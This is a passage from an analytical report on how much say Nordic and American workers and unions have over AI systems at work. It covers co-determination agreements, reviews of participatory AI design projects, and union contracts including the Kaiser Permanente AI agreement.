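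The Commercial Employees' Union had a similar experience with systems that direct warehouse staff to the goods they collect. It negotiated limits on which managers could see the data from one system, then discovered that another system was collecting much the same information. A representative also described employers reprogramming software to remove features that workers liked, such as the weight of each item and the distance to walk. Employers can therefore make a system's settings worse for workers after the union has finished negotiating.

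Agreements in Norwegian finance have a similar weakness. Kuldova and Rudningen regard the Finance Sector Union's company-level agreements on performance data as an example for other unions because they help representatives block unacceptable uses. In line with these agreements, customer service managers normally discuss the whole team's results. But they can still see each person's figures, and both managers and employees use them in pay negotiations. An experienced agent who takes the most complicated cases may look slow in these figures. The agreements do not cover cybersecurity monitoring.

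Unions cannot rely on inspectors to find such problems. Swedish labour inspectors told Lind and colleagues that they lacked the knowledge and tools to assess the risks of digital technology before 2023. They received training that year for a campaign of 1,557 inspections, but considered the training insufficient. A European trade union official quoted by Euronews (2025) said enforcement of agreements in this field was "very low" because it often depends on employees asking management how it might be monitoring them. The official also said that large unions such as Denmark's 3F can pay outside experts to help draft agreements, while many smaller ones cannot.

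Not all employers accepted that workers need to understand the software. One Swedish manager argued that warehouse workers know what problem the system solves and do not need to know how. That may be true when a worker only wants to find the next box, but it is less convincing when the worker wants to challenge a performance score produced by the same system.

### Why Danish and Swedish unions prefer agreements to laws

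Despite these difficulties, many Nordic unions are reluctant to demand new laws on AI. FAOS, a research centre at the University of Copenhagen, summarises an article by Anna Ilsøe and colleagues in *Social Partner Responses to AI in Denmark and Sweden* (2024). The summary reports that unions and employers in both countries are sceptical of legislation and prefer to negotiate. Danish unions and employers have mostly worked through collective agreements. Sweden has a longer history of digitisation commissions that bring unions and employers together with the government, partly because labour law has traditionally played a larger role there.

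The preference is partly self-interested, because unions and employers' organisations have more influence over rules they write themselves, and Nordic unions worry that European legislation will leave them less to negotiate. It is also practical, because an agreement can deal with the systems used in banking or warehousing, and the parties can revise it when it expires. Swedish unions have also traditionally welcomed new technology and are wary of laws that might hold it back. A representative of the Swedish confederation LO feared that companies would carry out the risk management required by the EU's AI Act and forget their existing duties to protect workers' health.

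Danish agreements from 2023 show what this approach produced early on:

- The agreement for freelance interpreters included rules on aspects of algorithmic management.
- Unions and employers in banking set up a working group on the ethical use of employee data.
- Two unions in the creative industries and an employers' organisation agreed to discuss AI and consider whether their agreements would need changes.

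The last two were commitments to keep talking, and neither by itself gave workers a say over a particular system. The technology agreements that Norwegian unions and employers have renewed since then also changed little.

Agreements may not cover workers such as Wolt's couriers, and a union cannot negotiate over a system it does not know about. The Swedish Transport Workers' Union has therefore asked for a legal change that would let unions, and not only individuals, complain to Sweden's data protection authority. Its 2024 report concluded that most employers broke the law on privacy and that employees had too little involvement when new technology arrived. The Norwegian call-centre union that got a monitoring system declared illegal shows how useful a union's right to complain could be.

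### Where the gap with the United States lies

The table combines the cases from Cox and Oosterwijk, Larsen and colleagues, and Lind and colleagues. Interviewees did not always describe the process precisely, so some of the levels of influence are minimums.

| Case | Stage at which workers had a say | Level of influence | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish retail, several systems | Introduction, after the decision | Information, or consultation in form only | Nothing reported |
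| Finnish bus depot | Use after introduction | At least consultation | How the depot used driving data |
| Finnish shift planning | Use after introduction | At least consultation | Final shifts |
| Norwegian staff survey, first company | Two weeks before introduction | Information | Nothing |
| Norwegian staff survey, second company | Introduction | At least consultation | The questions |
| Danish manufacturer, production data | Introduction | Negotiation | What the system records |
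| Danish manufacturer, smartwatches | Trial and introduction | Consultation | Pace of introduction |
| Wolt in Denmark | Later changes | Information and informal talks | Nothing reported |
| Swedish logistics, tracking of individuals | After introduction | Negotiation | Rules on use, reportedly broken |

Nearly all the changes came when or after the employer introduced the system. *It takes two to code* (Molina, Butollo and colleagues, 2023), which compares Denmark, Germany, Hungary and Spain, divides the issues into what data a system collects, how it processes that data, and how managers use the results. Nordic workers in these cases influenced what data was collected and how managers used the results. None of the cases shows workers changing how an algorithm weighs the data, which is usually the hardest part for an outsider to see and often belongs to a supplier.

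The clearest difference from the United States is therefore that Nordic workers have a formal channel for raising objections. The Norwegian representative who heard about the staff survey two weeks in advance could object that the employer should have discussed it earlier. A non-union American employee would have no such channel, and an American union might be able to negotiate only over the effects of the employer's decision.

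The Nordic countries and the United States differ less in how often workers use a formal channel for influence than in whether they have one. Many Nordic employers went ahead with AI before consulting anyone, and many worker representatives lacked the time or knowledge to stop them. The rights were not properly applied in these cases, and the second Norwegian company shows that they can work when they are. Still, counting legal rights exaggerates how often Nordic workers take part.

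The gap in results is the hardest to judge and probably the smallest. Much of what Nordic workers won limits how managers use data, and American telecom unions have won some similar limits on discipline. The Danish manufacturer's ban on individual data goes further, because it changed what the software records. So the sceptical view is too strong if it means that Nordic workers influence only how a system is introduced, though it still fits most of these cases. None of the studies compared a Nordic workplace with an American one. A better test would follow one scheduling or survey product sold in both places and compare the settings employers ended up with.

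## How often participatory AI projects change the system

The Nordic employers in these case studies mostly wanted a working system and consulted staff, if at all, as part of getting one. The organisers of participatory AI projects, often university researchers, by contrast set out to involve the people a system will affect. Their projects therefore give some idea of what participation achieves when those in charge want it.

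No reliable figure exists for how often participatory AI projects change the system. The most useful count covers 80 research papers from 2023 and earlier. About one project in ten let participants give their views on the AI model itself, and none let them decide against using AI.

### What counts as influence

Suppose a call centre invites ten agents to help design software that scores calls. They might influence:

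- whether to go ahead, by persuading the company to drop the project or tackle a different problem
- the objective, by changing what the software treats as a good call
- the data, by keeping information such as tone of voice out of the score
- the interface, by changing how the software displays or explains a score.

Even a change to the interface can be useful, because agents who can see why a call scored badly can dispute the score more easily, but it doesn't change the score itself. Only the first three give agents a say in what the system does, and sceptics think workers rarely have that kind of influence.

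To be sure that the agents changed a decision, a reviewer would need to know what the company would have done without them, which published papers seldom record. Reviews therefore mostly count the decisions that participants could comment or vote on, even though participants may not have changed them.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as participation, and Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) point out in *Power to the People?* that the field has no agreed minimum standard. They discuss ImageNet, a collection of roughly 14 million pictures for training image-recognition systems, whose makers used more than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries to check the images. These workers directly affected the data, but someone else had defined their task. A review that counted such workers as participants would find participation almost everywhere.

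*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) has the most detailed scale, with four levels of participation. At the lowest level, designers consult people about their preferences. At the second, they include people in discussing options the designers have already defined, and at the third, they collaborate with people on new designs. At the fourth, participants own the process and decide both the outcome and how to reach it.

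This scale describes how people worked together, unlike the similar-looking levels of influence in labour law, which describe what people have to do. A company can collaborate with its staff for a year and still refuse when they propose something expensive.

### Coding a medical project

A reviewer could apply the scale, for example, to Project Sepsis, which developed an AI model to recognise sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Magana Arango and Shilton report in *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks* that clinicians judged how accurately the model identified known cases, and that the project adjusted the model in response. Nurses helped design the interface.

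Delgado and colleagues ask four questions about each project: why the organisers involved people, what those people could change, who took part, and what form their participation took. Here, the organisers probably wanted an accurate model that staff could use. The clinicians could change more than the nurses because they influenced the model, while the nurses influenced only the interface. The question of who took part is hard to answer without knowing who selected the staff. The clinicians' participation was close to consultation, since they gave feedback and someone else acted on it. The nurses may have collaborated, depending on how much of the design was theirs.

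So the clinicians may have had the less active role but the greater effect on the system. A single label such as "co-design" would hide this difference. It would also hide what happened when clinicians and developers disagreed, which is the best test of the clinicians' power.

*Power and Public Participation in AI* (Corbett, Denton and Erete, 2023) used a well-known "ladder" of citizen participation, which runs from no real participation up to citizen control, to rate recent research. Most of the research informed or consulted people instead of sharing decisions with them, but the wording of many papers made it hard to tell how much power participants had.

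WeBuildAI would score higher than Project Sepsis. Researchers and volunteers built an algorithm for 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit, to run a service that transports donated food. Participants scored the factors the algorithm should take into account, and later chose the model that best reflected their beliefs. They therefore helped set the objective, including the balance between fairness and efficiency. Letting them do so was probably easier than it would be in a company, because the algorithm did not threaten the volunteers' wages or jobs.

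### Ten early projects

Researchers were asking what participation had achieved before AI became common at work. *Participatory Design Projects* (Clement, Griffiths and van den Besselaar, 1992) began with 25 papers from a decade of conferences on computers and work. The researchers sent a questionnaire to an author of each paper, received 15 replies and studied the ten projects with the fullest answers. Seven of the ten were Nordic, including UTOPIA, and none was American.

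Clement and colleagues asked what happened after each project, though they did not rate its influence. When a project's main aim was to build a computer system, people usually kept using the system. Software from a German project was still running years later, and a Norwegian case-handling system sold unexpectedly well to town planning departments. Participatory projects therefore produced more working systems than the history of the best-known union projects suggests.

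The Florence project's system for nurses worked until the computer broke down the following year. The nurses wanted it back, but the supplier did not repair the computer, though its contract required it to. Clement and colleagues blame this partly on the nurses' weak position in the hospital.

Staff participation usually ended while the software was still in use. Researchers had started nearly all the projects and brought most of the money, and staff stopped participating when the researchers left. Siv Friis, who led two Swedish projects, said the traditional organisation of work returned "the minute most of the research projects stopped". Some Norwegian projects made lasting participation a main goal, and in those it continued. It matters more with AI if participation ends early, because suppliers keep updating the systems.

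### Counts of AI projects

Delgado and colleagues searched computing conferences for papers that described using participatory methods to design an AI system. Two researchers coded the 80 selected papers.

| What participants could influence | Projects (of 80) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the interface | 80 | 100% |
| The system's scope and purpose | 8 | 10% |
| The model, such as its features, objective or decision threshold | 8 | 10% |
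| Whether to use AI at all | 0 | 0% |

The two groups of eight may overlap, so between 10% and 20% of the projects gave participants a chance to influence the purpose or the model. The share in which participants changed either one could be lower.

Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects, and only three projects involved community members throughout. Of the 68 projects that asked people for their preferences or values, 57 did so only once.

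Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who wrote these papers. Several had wanted to give participants more power but lacked the time or money. In companies, participation had to fit targets set by senior management. In universities, it had to fit semesters, grants and the pressure to publish. Often the decision to deploy AI had already been made, and only how to deploy it was still open.

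The most recent large count seems more encouraging. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) presents a database of 131 projects and records the stages at which people took part. A project can be counted at more than one stage.

| Stage | Projects (of 131) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Collecting data | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
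| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Training the model | 16 | 12% |
| Developing the model | 9 | 7% |

Communities led 39 of the projects, another 26 used co-design, and 22 involved participatory governance. Only six were public consultations.

This does not mean that participants became much more powerful after 2023. Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, and left out those that only tested a product on users. The database also focuses on public, civic and humanitarian work. Some community-led projects may have no employer or client to overrule the participants. Speakers of African languages, for example, have built translation systems for their own languages. Mushkani warns against treating the figures as estimates of how common each kind of participation is.

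In both counts, however, few projects gave participants a role in the model itself. Delgado and colleagues found that 10% of projects let people influence the model, and in Mushkani's database 12% involved them in training it and 7% in developing it. The methods differ too much for the similar percentages to mean much, but participants seem to shape the model much less often than they take part in the discussion around it.

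Researchers agree less about who defines the problem. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) concludes that most projects consult people briefly and leave the definition of the problem to experts. Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026), in *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, found that 18 of the 26 papers they reviewed concentrated on defining the problem. Both could be right, because a project can ask people about a problem without letting them choose it. Many of the 26 papers also proposed theories or methods instead of building a system.

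Of the papers Lupetti and colleagues reviewed, only five attempted or recommended an equal partnership between researchers and participants. Ten described an exchange of information to guide the design. The review looked for papers whose abstracts mentioned justice, which were probably more likely than most to favor sharing power.

Changing the model may also be getting harder. Many employers now use systems based on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, and training one can cost more than a billion dollars. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, accept that no local participatory process can realistically influence that training. They think participation has the best chance in adapting a foundation model to a particular kind of work, because staff can still influence the extra training data and how the system behaves.

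### Projects involving workers

None of these recent reviews reports how many projects involved employees rather than patients, residents or consumers, or how many had union support. Most of the early projects took place at work, and Clement and colleagues name a union as a partner in at least four of the ten.

Unions made a practical difference. In a Danish project, management allowed meetings at the workplace only after the union pressed for them. At a Canadian university, a researcher and a representative of the staff union started a project to give secretaries more control over their new computers. The project involved 25 people and paid for temporary staff to cover their work during meetings. A later strike led the university to create a training programme modelled on the project. This is the clearest case among the ten of a union making the results last, although the union won training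 rather than different software.

Having a union did not guarantee influence, though. Some unions preferred sitting on a steering committee to practical design work, and the Danish researchers never gained the trust of the national unions. Participants could also defer to researchers, as when one user in a Swedish project told them, "you are the expert, so who are we to dispute your decisions".

The recent worker projects are harder to assess. One of the 26 papers that Lupetti and colleagues classify aims to give service workers more power over the technology used to manage them. Lupetti and colleagues class it as an exchange of information at the problem stage, so it does not show that an employer changed a system. Another paper describes work with clinicians on software that explains its diagnoses. The clinicians took part as experts, not as representatives of colleagues whose work the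 software might change.

*From Tool to Agent* (2026) takes a common American approach. Its researchers used mailing lists and flyers to find 16 people who worked with AI in healthcare, finance or management. They interviewed each person, ran a co-design session and paid participants $50. This is a reasonable way to learn what workers need from AI, but the 16 took part as individuals, and no employer or developer would have to act on their ideas.

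### Why published projects are a poor sample

Researchers have more reason to write about a project that produced something than about one that collapsed early, which probably makes participation look more successful than it is. The published record also leaves out what might be participation's greatest successes. If call-centre agents persuaded their company to fix its bills instead of buying scoring software, there would be no AI system to describe, and the project would not have qualified for the review by Delgado and colleagues. Their finding that nobody could reject AI is therefore partly a result of how they chose the papers, as they acknowledge by noting that these were "AI projects" from the start.

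Researchers also tend to judge their own work. The ten early projects are known mainly through the people who ran them, and Clement had run the Canadian one. Reviewers of AI papers likewise depend on the organisers' descriptions of their workshops, which participants might remember differently.

Few researchers return to see what lasted. None of the ten early projects had received an in-depth follow-up, and Mushkani could find an end date for only 29 of the 131 newer ones. Records also disappear. When Magana Arango and Shilton repeated their 2023 search for projects in 2024, information about government projects in several countries had vanished after changes of leadership.

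The reviews also overlap, so their results cannot simply be added together. Mushkani's database includes records from the 95 projects collected by Magana Arango and Shilton, who aimed for variety and stopped searching when new projects no longer added a new region, method or theory. Some reviews do not measure influence at all. For example, *RelAItionship Building* (2025) covers 37 projects but examines how they recruited people.

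The samples are especially poor for comparing the United States with the Nordic countries. The United States has 35 projects in Mushkani's database, more than any other country, although American workers have few rights to take part. But Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, so projects described only in a Nordic language could easily be missing. Union negotiations would rarely appear in any language, because neither side needs to call them participatory AI or write a paper about them. Yet they can change a system more than most design workshops do, as when workers at the Danish manufacturer stopped their employer from recording individual output.

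### Token participation and the case for limited consultation

Besides saying that participation achieves little, critics argue that it can lend approval to decisions that have already been made. Sherry Arnstein, who devised the ladder of participation in 1969, wrote that participation without a transfer of power lets those in charge "claim that all sides were considered", as Birhane and colleagues recall. For example, a hospital could announce that nurses had helped design its scheduling software when they had only chosen how the calendar looked. If nurses then complained about their shifts, the hospital might tell them that their colleagues had approved the system.

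In *The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) compare nine participatory projects and warn that late consultation often feels tokenistic, because people can no longer influence the basic design. They consider it an open question whether such projects shift power or mostly support existing plans.

Some of the researchers Delgado and colleagues interviewed defended limited consultation. One admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, but argued that this was better than nothing and that getting most of the way to a better product was worthwhile. Participants also have jobs and families, and few would want to attend every design meeting. The nurses in the Florence project had to keep up their normal duties while they took part.

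Workers can influence an AI product even without formal power over its development. The clinicians in Project Sepsis had no evident power to insist on changes, but the project team adjusted the model in response to their feedback.

Delgado and colleagues reply that some participation is worse than none, because it can exploit people's time and knowledge or replace a process that would have given them more power. For instance, a manager who has already held a workshop may see no need to meet the union. This danger is plausible, but their study did not measure how often it occurs. They recommend that organisers specify at the start how much say participants will have, which would at least make that influence harder to exaggerate afterwards.

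Consultation can also backfire on an employer that only wants approval. Peter Mambrey, who worked on the German projects in the early review, found that taking part made people more aware of the gap between their own goals and what the specialists had designed, but not more willing to accept the technology. Even a modest workshop can therefore produce well-informed critics, though the organiser of a voluntary workshop can go ahead as planned without answering them. A Norwegian employer covered by the agreement between LO and NHO must give reasons for rejecting the union representatives' arguments.

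## Whether American unions can win influence over AI under present law

American unions have to bargain for the explanation that a Norwegian union can count on when its employer rejects its arguments, though some have won much more. Unions that can stop production have mostly used that power to limit employers' use of AI and to get money for workers who lose out because of it. The agreement that promises workers the earliest involvement, at the health-care organisation Kaiser Permanente, only lets them advise.

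### How Kaiser Permanente and its unions came to discuss AI

Kaiser Permanente is a non-profit that sells health insurance and runs the hospitals and clinics where its 12.9 million members go for treatment. It has more than 240,000 employees. The Alliance of Health Care Unions represents about 62,000 of them, including nurses, technicians and service staff.

Kaiser and its unions set up a formal partnership in 1997, after a period of strikes. One of their first agreements protects employees from layoffs when Kaiser restructures or brings in new technology. Since 2005 they have run unit-based teams, in which staff, managers and often doctors from one department meet regularly to discuss how to improve their work. Kaiser now has more than 3,500 of these teams.

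*Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) is the fullest account of the AI talks. Thomas Kochan, an MIT professor who has studied the partnership since it began, suggested to the Alliance's leaders in autumn 2024 that a separate group should discuss AI, and he showed them a framework for involving workers from the time the problem is defined. He and his colleagues then observed the bargaining. They could attend the unions' private meetings but not management's, and Kaiser and the Alliance could comment on a draft before publication. The researchers' account is detailed and often candid, but they clearly wanted the experiment to succeed.

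In February 2025, before the talks, about 300 union leaders and 80 Kaiser leaders held a joint conference. Some of the workers there feared for their jobs, while others already used AI at work. The AI subgroup, with 17 representatives from each side, then met six times between May and August. Each meeting lasted two or three days, and together they took more than 150 hours.

The subgroup used interest-based bargaining, in which each side explains why it wants something before anyone proposes terms. Its members heard from Kaiser's head of AI, a work psychologist, and a surgeon who had helped introduce surgical robots. They also used chatbots to sort their ideas.

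Job losses hardly came up, because the existing agreement on layoffs covered them. As at Deutsche Telekom, this probably made it easier for the unions to discuss how new tools should work instead of whether to resist them.

### The dispute over "inception"

The hardest argument was over when workers should become involved. The unions wanted to be involved from "inception", when Kaiser was still deciding what problem to solve and whether technology was the answer. They described tools that Kaiser had bought without first asking the people who would use them, and others for which it had asked for suggestions but not included them. They also argued that involving workers early would save time, because staff would find a tool's flaws before Kaiser had paid for it.

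Managers often agreed in principle, but some thought the earliest realistic point to involve workers was when Kaiser began planning how to introduce a product. They worried about speed, confidentiality and the technical knowledge needed to compare products. One manager added that ideas and pilot projects start all over the organisation, so nobody could say exactly when inception was, and promising to involve workers then would lead to endless grievances.

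The objection to the word was reasonable, but it was weaker against the idea behind it, because the contract could have named a clearer moment, such as before Kaiser signs with a supplier. Sweden's Co-Determination Act avoids the difficulty by requiring talks before the employer decides, regardless of when the plan first arose.

The unions also asked repeatedly for a list of the AI tools already in use. Managers replied that a list might not be feasible because Kaiser's regions and units buy technology separately. Even an employer that is willing to consult workers about its AI systems will struggle to do so if it cannot list them.

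Union representatives suggested joining Kaiser's existing technology committees, but managers objected that these dealt with financial and confidential matters. Some managers wanted no new committee at all, and told the researchers privately that they saw little value in some of Kaiser's existing joint committees. The unions were mostly negotiating with managers who did not choose Kaiser's technology.

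A smaller dispute concerned the right to override an AI system's recommendations. Managers pointed out that the law already makes licensed clinicians responsible for their decisions. The unions also represent staff without licences and wanted their judgement protected too. The two sides settled on a sentence under which AI shall complement "clinical judgment and professional practice", with the ability to intervene "as appropriate".

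### What the agreed text gives workers

Kochan and colleagues call the agreement between Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, *AI and Technology* (2025), a landmark and the first comprehensive attempt by a major health-care employer to involve workers in every phase of AI decisions. The agreement's wording is more cautious. Employees' input "will be incorporated" into the life of AI systems, but the stages listed, from identifying problems to evaluation, are only those that this "may include", and the word "inception" does not appear.

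The main new body is a national task force with five members from each side, meant to include senior union leaders and executives with experience of technology. Kaiser shares its plans with the task force, which can discuss them and make recommendations on development, introduction and training. Its members may also raise the use of AI in hiring, performance evaluation and discipline. Under the text, the task force cannot stop or delay a system, and Kaiser does not have to follow its recommendations or explain why it rejects them. In the terms used for Nordic rights, the task force gives the unions information and consultation.

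Suppose Kaiser wants scheduling software for its hospitals in California and Oregon. The task force should hear about the project because it affects more than one of Kaiser's regional markets. It could recommend that nurses help write the requirements, but Kaiser could still buy the software without their help. If the project covered only Oregon, the task force would not have to be shown it, although its members could agree to review it if it was large enough.

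The unit-based teams can act earlier. The agreement provides for training them to spot problems that technology might solve, and for improving an internal database so that good ideas can spread between departments. A team of nurses could propose, for example, that AI draft discharge instructions. Few American workers have this kind of say in choosing the problem. But being able to propose new systems offers little help to nurses who object to one that someone else has chosen.

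The agreement gives workers less influence over monitoring. Kaiser must tell the union about any new AI that "will be implemented" to track productivity or performance, which suggests that Kaiser may already have decided to use the system by then. But the agreement leaves existing local duties in place, so unions can still bargain over a system's effects.

UNAC/UHCP (2026), one of the Alliance's largest member unions, told its members that they now "have a voice in new technology and AI". The agreement does give them a voice, but a weaker one than its reputation suggests. Kaiser's task force resembles a Danish cooperation committee, but it has ten people for 62,000 workers, while a Danish company with 35 employees can have its own committee.

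### Two strikes and 52 local contracts

The two sides approved the AI terms in August 2025, while still arguing about pay. The national agreement expired at the end of September without a replacement. In October Kaiser offered raises of 21.5% over four years, and about 45,000 workers held a five-day strike, according to OPB's *Northwest Kaiser staff reach tentative deal after months of negotiations* (2026).

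The national talks then broke down. The Alliance of Health Care Unions' open letter *The Alliance will not be divided! It's time for a fair contract!* accused Kaiser of walking out of them on 15 December. Early in 2026, Kaiser announced that it would settle the remaining issues with each local union instead. Bloomberg Government's *Kaiser Health Staff Strike Over Unfair Labor Practice Claims* (2026) reported that about 31,000 nurses and other staff in California and Hawaii began an open-ended strike on 26 January. They returned after four weeks, and the unions accepted the 21.5% raise that Kaiser had offered in October.

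In April, *Alliance union agreements ratified* (Holmes and Peasnall, 2026) announced to Kaiser's staff that employees had ratified 52 local contracts. The AI terms survived, and UFCW Local 400 (2026) and other unions presented them to members as part of the deal. The terms therefore appear to be in force, but less securely than the pay rises.

The unions and Kaiser divided the old national agreement according to the distinction in American law between mandatory and permissive subjects of bargaining. Pay, benefits and protections against subcontracting went into the local contracts. Local unions can now enforce these terms through their own grievance procedures, according to a member guide from the Oregon Federation of Nurses and Health Professionals, OFNHP (2026). The partnership's structures went into a separate Partnership Addendum, and the guide lists workers' voice in AI among them. Kochan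 and colleagues instead describe the AI terms as an addendum to each local contract, but the union's guide is more specific about where the terms went.

The addendum may not last in its present form. An unsigned draft, Kaiser Permanente's *KP Proposal to ONFHP and HNHP* (2026), gives it an initial term ending on 31 December 2026. The draft also calls for talks on how to "reconstitute" the whole partnership, to finish by that date unless both sides extend them. If the two sides cannot agree on a new term, the addendum continues for as long as the underlying partnership agreement does. If the signed version is the same, Kaiser cannot end the AI terms just by letting the initial term run out, but those terms depend on the partnership's survival.

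The task force was due within 120 days of ratification, which would have been between late July and mid-August 2026. In July, Kochan and colleagues still treated its launch as a future step. A summary published on 28 September, MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*, describes the task force's purpose but mentions no meeting. Neither Kaiser nor the Alliance appears to have announced one since. The task force may have met in private, but there is no public sign yet that the agreement has affected any AI system.

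Money is less of an obstacle for the Alliance than it was for many Nordic representatives, who often had no time to study new systems. According to the draft, Kaiser will pay $11 million a year, up from $8 million, into a trust that funds the Alliance's partnership work. The money could pay for union staff who understand the technology, provided they have a task force to advise.

### Kaiser workers outside the agreement

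Other Kaiser employees have had to fight management over AI, as is usual in the United States. According to Newsday, about 2,400 mental health professionals in Northern California held a one-day strike in March 2026 over fears that Kaiser was replacing therapists with AI. More than 23,000 nurses joined them. The therapists' union is not part of the Alliance.

Kaiser Permanente (2026) called the claim false. It said that AI does not make care decisions, and that Kaiser had doubled its mental health workforce in ten years and never cut the number of clinicians in Northern California through layoffs. It accused the union of reading too much into old contract language and a new proposal on technology. Kaiser's record is reassuring, but it does not bind Kaiser in future, and the therapists wanted a binding commitment.

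Nurses who give advice by telephone from call centres have similar complaints. The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026) reports that they believe monitoring software and AI put speed and savings ahead of safety. They raised this in July, before their own contract talks.

The contrast suggests that Kaiser's management is not equally willing to share decisions about AI with all its unions. The Alliance entered the talks with a long-standing partnership, protection from layoffs and a common position agreed among its unions. But AI may threaten jobs or increase monitoring more directly in the work of the therapists and call-centre nurses, so the comparison cannot show how much the partnership itself achieved.

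### Writers, actors, hotel workers and dockers

The best-known American agreements on AI mostly apply once an employer wants to use it. They limit that use, compensate the people it harms, or both.

Film and television writers won limits on studios' use of AI in the contract that ended their 2023 strike. A studio cannot make a writer use AI, and must tell writers when material it gives them came from AI. Text written by AI does not count as source material, so a studio cannot use an AI-written first draft to reduce a writer's credit or pay. The studios also agreed to meet the writers' union at least twice a year, if it asks, to discuss how they use and plan to use generative AI. These meetings could give writers early information, but the studios only have to discuss their plans.

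The actors' 2023 contract requires a studio to get an actor's consent before making or using a digital replica of that actor, and generally to pay for it. A studio that wants to use a wholly artificial performer in place of a human must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. The actors built on these terms in their June 2026 agreement.

This amounts to co-decision, but each actor exercises it alone and only over their own likeness. A star can refuse a replica and keep the part, while the studio may replace an unknown actor who refuses. The union's right to bargain over artificial performers protects actors as a group, but it is not a veto.

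Las Vegas hotel and casino workers concentrated on notice and compensation. In November 2023 the Culinary Union, the local branch of UNITE HERE, settled with three large casino companies shortly before a strike deadline. The contracts provide up to six months' notice of new technology that affects jobs, and severance pay of $2,000 for each year worked if technology eliminates a job. A housekeeper with fifteen years' service would receive $30,000. Such payments could deter an employer from adopting a system that saves little money, but they give the housekeeper no part in choosing or designing the system.

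UNITE HERE has also reached a company-wide agreement with Aramark, which runs catering at stadiums and convention centres. Kochan and colleagues describe the agreement as a framework for local talks on new technology. It resembles the two-level bargaining of the Nordic countries, but covers one company instead of an industry.

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts have the strongest rule. Their contract, ratified in February 2025 after a three-day strike the previous October, bans fully automated port equipment. Employers also have to settle staffing and job protections before they bring in partly automated equipment. Until 2030, employers cannot lift the ban without the union's agreement, which amounts to co-decision on full automation. Even Swedish unions have no general right to block a machine. But the dockworkers use this power to keep a technology out rather than to help decide how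 it should work.

### Microsoft's agreements with unions

Microsoft develops AI and uses it in its own workplaces. In 2022 it agreed with the telecom union CWA not to oppose union campaigns at the video game company Activision Blizzard, which it was then trying to buy. Testers at ZeniMax, a game company Microsoft already owned, formed a union with the CWA soon afterwards. In December 2023 Microsoft agreed to notify them when its use of AI might affect their work, and to bargain over the effects if they asked.

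The same month, Microsoft announced a partnership with the AFL-CIO. It promised to teach union leaders and workers about AI, to support policies that help workers acquire technical skills, and to draw on workers' experience when developing its technology. It also set out terms for staying neutral when its own workers organise.

Microsoft's promise about development is unusual because it comes from the company that builds the AI. If it works, a union of nurses or call-centre agents could influence a product before their employer sees it. But sharing ideas is consultation at most. No contract obliges Microsoft to act on those ideas, and a worker whose employer buys a Microsoft product gains no right to discuss it.

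The American Federation of Teachers has a similar relationship with several AI companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI. After one of its officials described this work to the Kaiser subgroup, Kochan and colleagues concluded from the presentation that developers are "hungry" for contact with potential users. That is easy to believe, since unions have good access to their millions of members. Companies can therefore benefit from these partnerships without changing their products.

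In a third approach, Pennsylvania's state government agreed with the Service Employees International Union to run a pilot project on how state employees might use AI, followed by an evaluation. Kochan and colleagues think this may be the closest to the Kaiser agreement, because it gives workers a way to examine changes in their work.

| Agreement | What workers mainly gained | Earliest stage | Highest level of influence |
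|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance | A say in choosing and introducing systems | Choosing the problem | Consultation |
| Writers and studios | Limits on use | Introduction | Co-decision over a writer's own use of AI |
| Actors and studios | Limits on use, and payment | Introduction | Co-decision over an actor's own replica |
| Las Vegas hotels and casinos | Notice and payment for lost jobs | Introduction | Negotiation |
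| East and Gulf Coast ports | Limits on use | Buying | Co-decision over full automation |
| Microsoft and ZeniMax testers | Notice and bargaining over effects | Introduction | Negotiation |
| Microsoft and the AFL-CIO | A channel to the developer | Design | Consultation |

The agreements that cover the earliest stages only provide for workers to be consulted, and those that require workers' consent apply to a narrow set of uses. None gives a union an equal role in designing a system.

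### How many American contracts mention AI

No national count of American contracts with AI terms seems to exist. Private employers and unions generally don't have to publish their contracts, and many clauses on "new technology" cover AI without naming it. Kochan and colleagues point to *Negotiating Tech*, an extensive inventory of technology clauses that Lisa Kresge compiled at the University of California, Berkeley and updated in July 2025. Unions can find wording to copy in it, but because it is a collection of examples, it can't be used to estimate what share of contracts has such terms.

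About 171,000 writers and actors took part in the 2023 strikes. Adding the Alliance's 62,000 members at Kaiser, some 35,000 casino workers and about 25,000 dockworkers brings the rough total to just under 300,000, or around 0.2% of American employees. Including telecom workers, other hotel staff and members of smaller unions would raise the figure, but even five times as many people would be only 1%.

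About one in nine employees has a union contract, so at most that share can have contract terms on AI. The number who do is probably rising. At an AFL-CIO summit on AI in March 2026, participants called for unions to prioritize rules on surveillance, data privacy and automated personnel decisions in bargaining. Most contracts last several years, though, so a union that signed one in 2025 may have to wait until 2028 or later to ask for more.

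### What the successes have in common

The unions of writers, actors, casino workers and dockworkers each represent most of the people who do that work for the employers concerned, and those employers cannot easily replace them during a strike. The casino companies settled just before a strike deadline, and the studios accepted limits on AI only after months-long strikes. These cases support the power explanation and show that American law does not prevent a strong union from winning serious restrictions.

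A strike threat explains much less at Kaiser. The two sides approved the AI terms before either strike, and the strikes did not raise the 21.5% pay offer. Kochan and colleagues credit interest-based bargaining, and argue that ordinary negotiation could not have produced the same result. That argument goes beyond their evidence, since they observed one negotiation and had no similar employer for comparison. They also credit solidarity among the Alliance's unions and accept that workers need some leverage. The earlier protection from layoffs probably mattered too, and it came out of the labour unrest of the 1990s.

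Microsoft is the clearest example of a willing employer, because hardly any of its staff had a union when it began making these agreements. Goodwill was not its only reason, since in 2022 it needed regulators to approve its purchase of Activision Blizzard, and the CWA supported the deal after reaching an agreement with Microsoft. An employer's willingness can therefore come from pressure outside the workplace, and may fade when that pressure eases.

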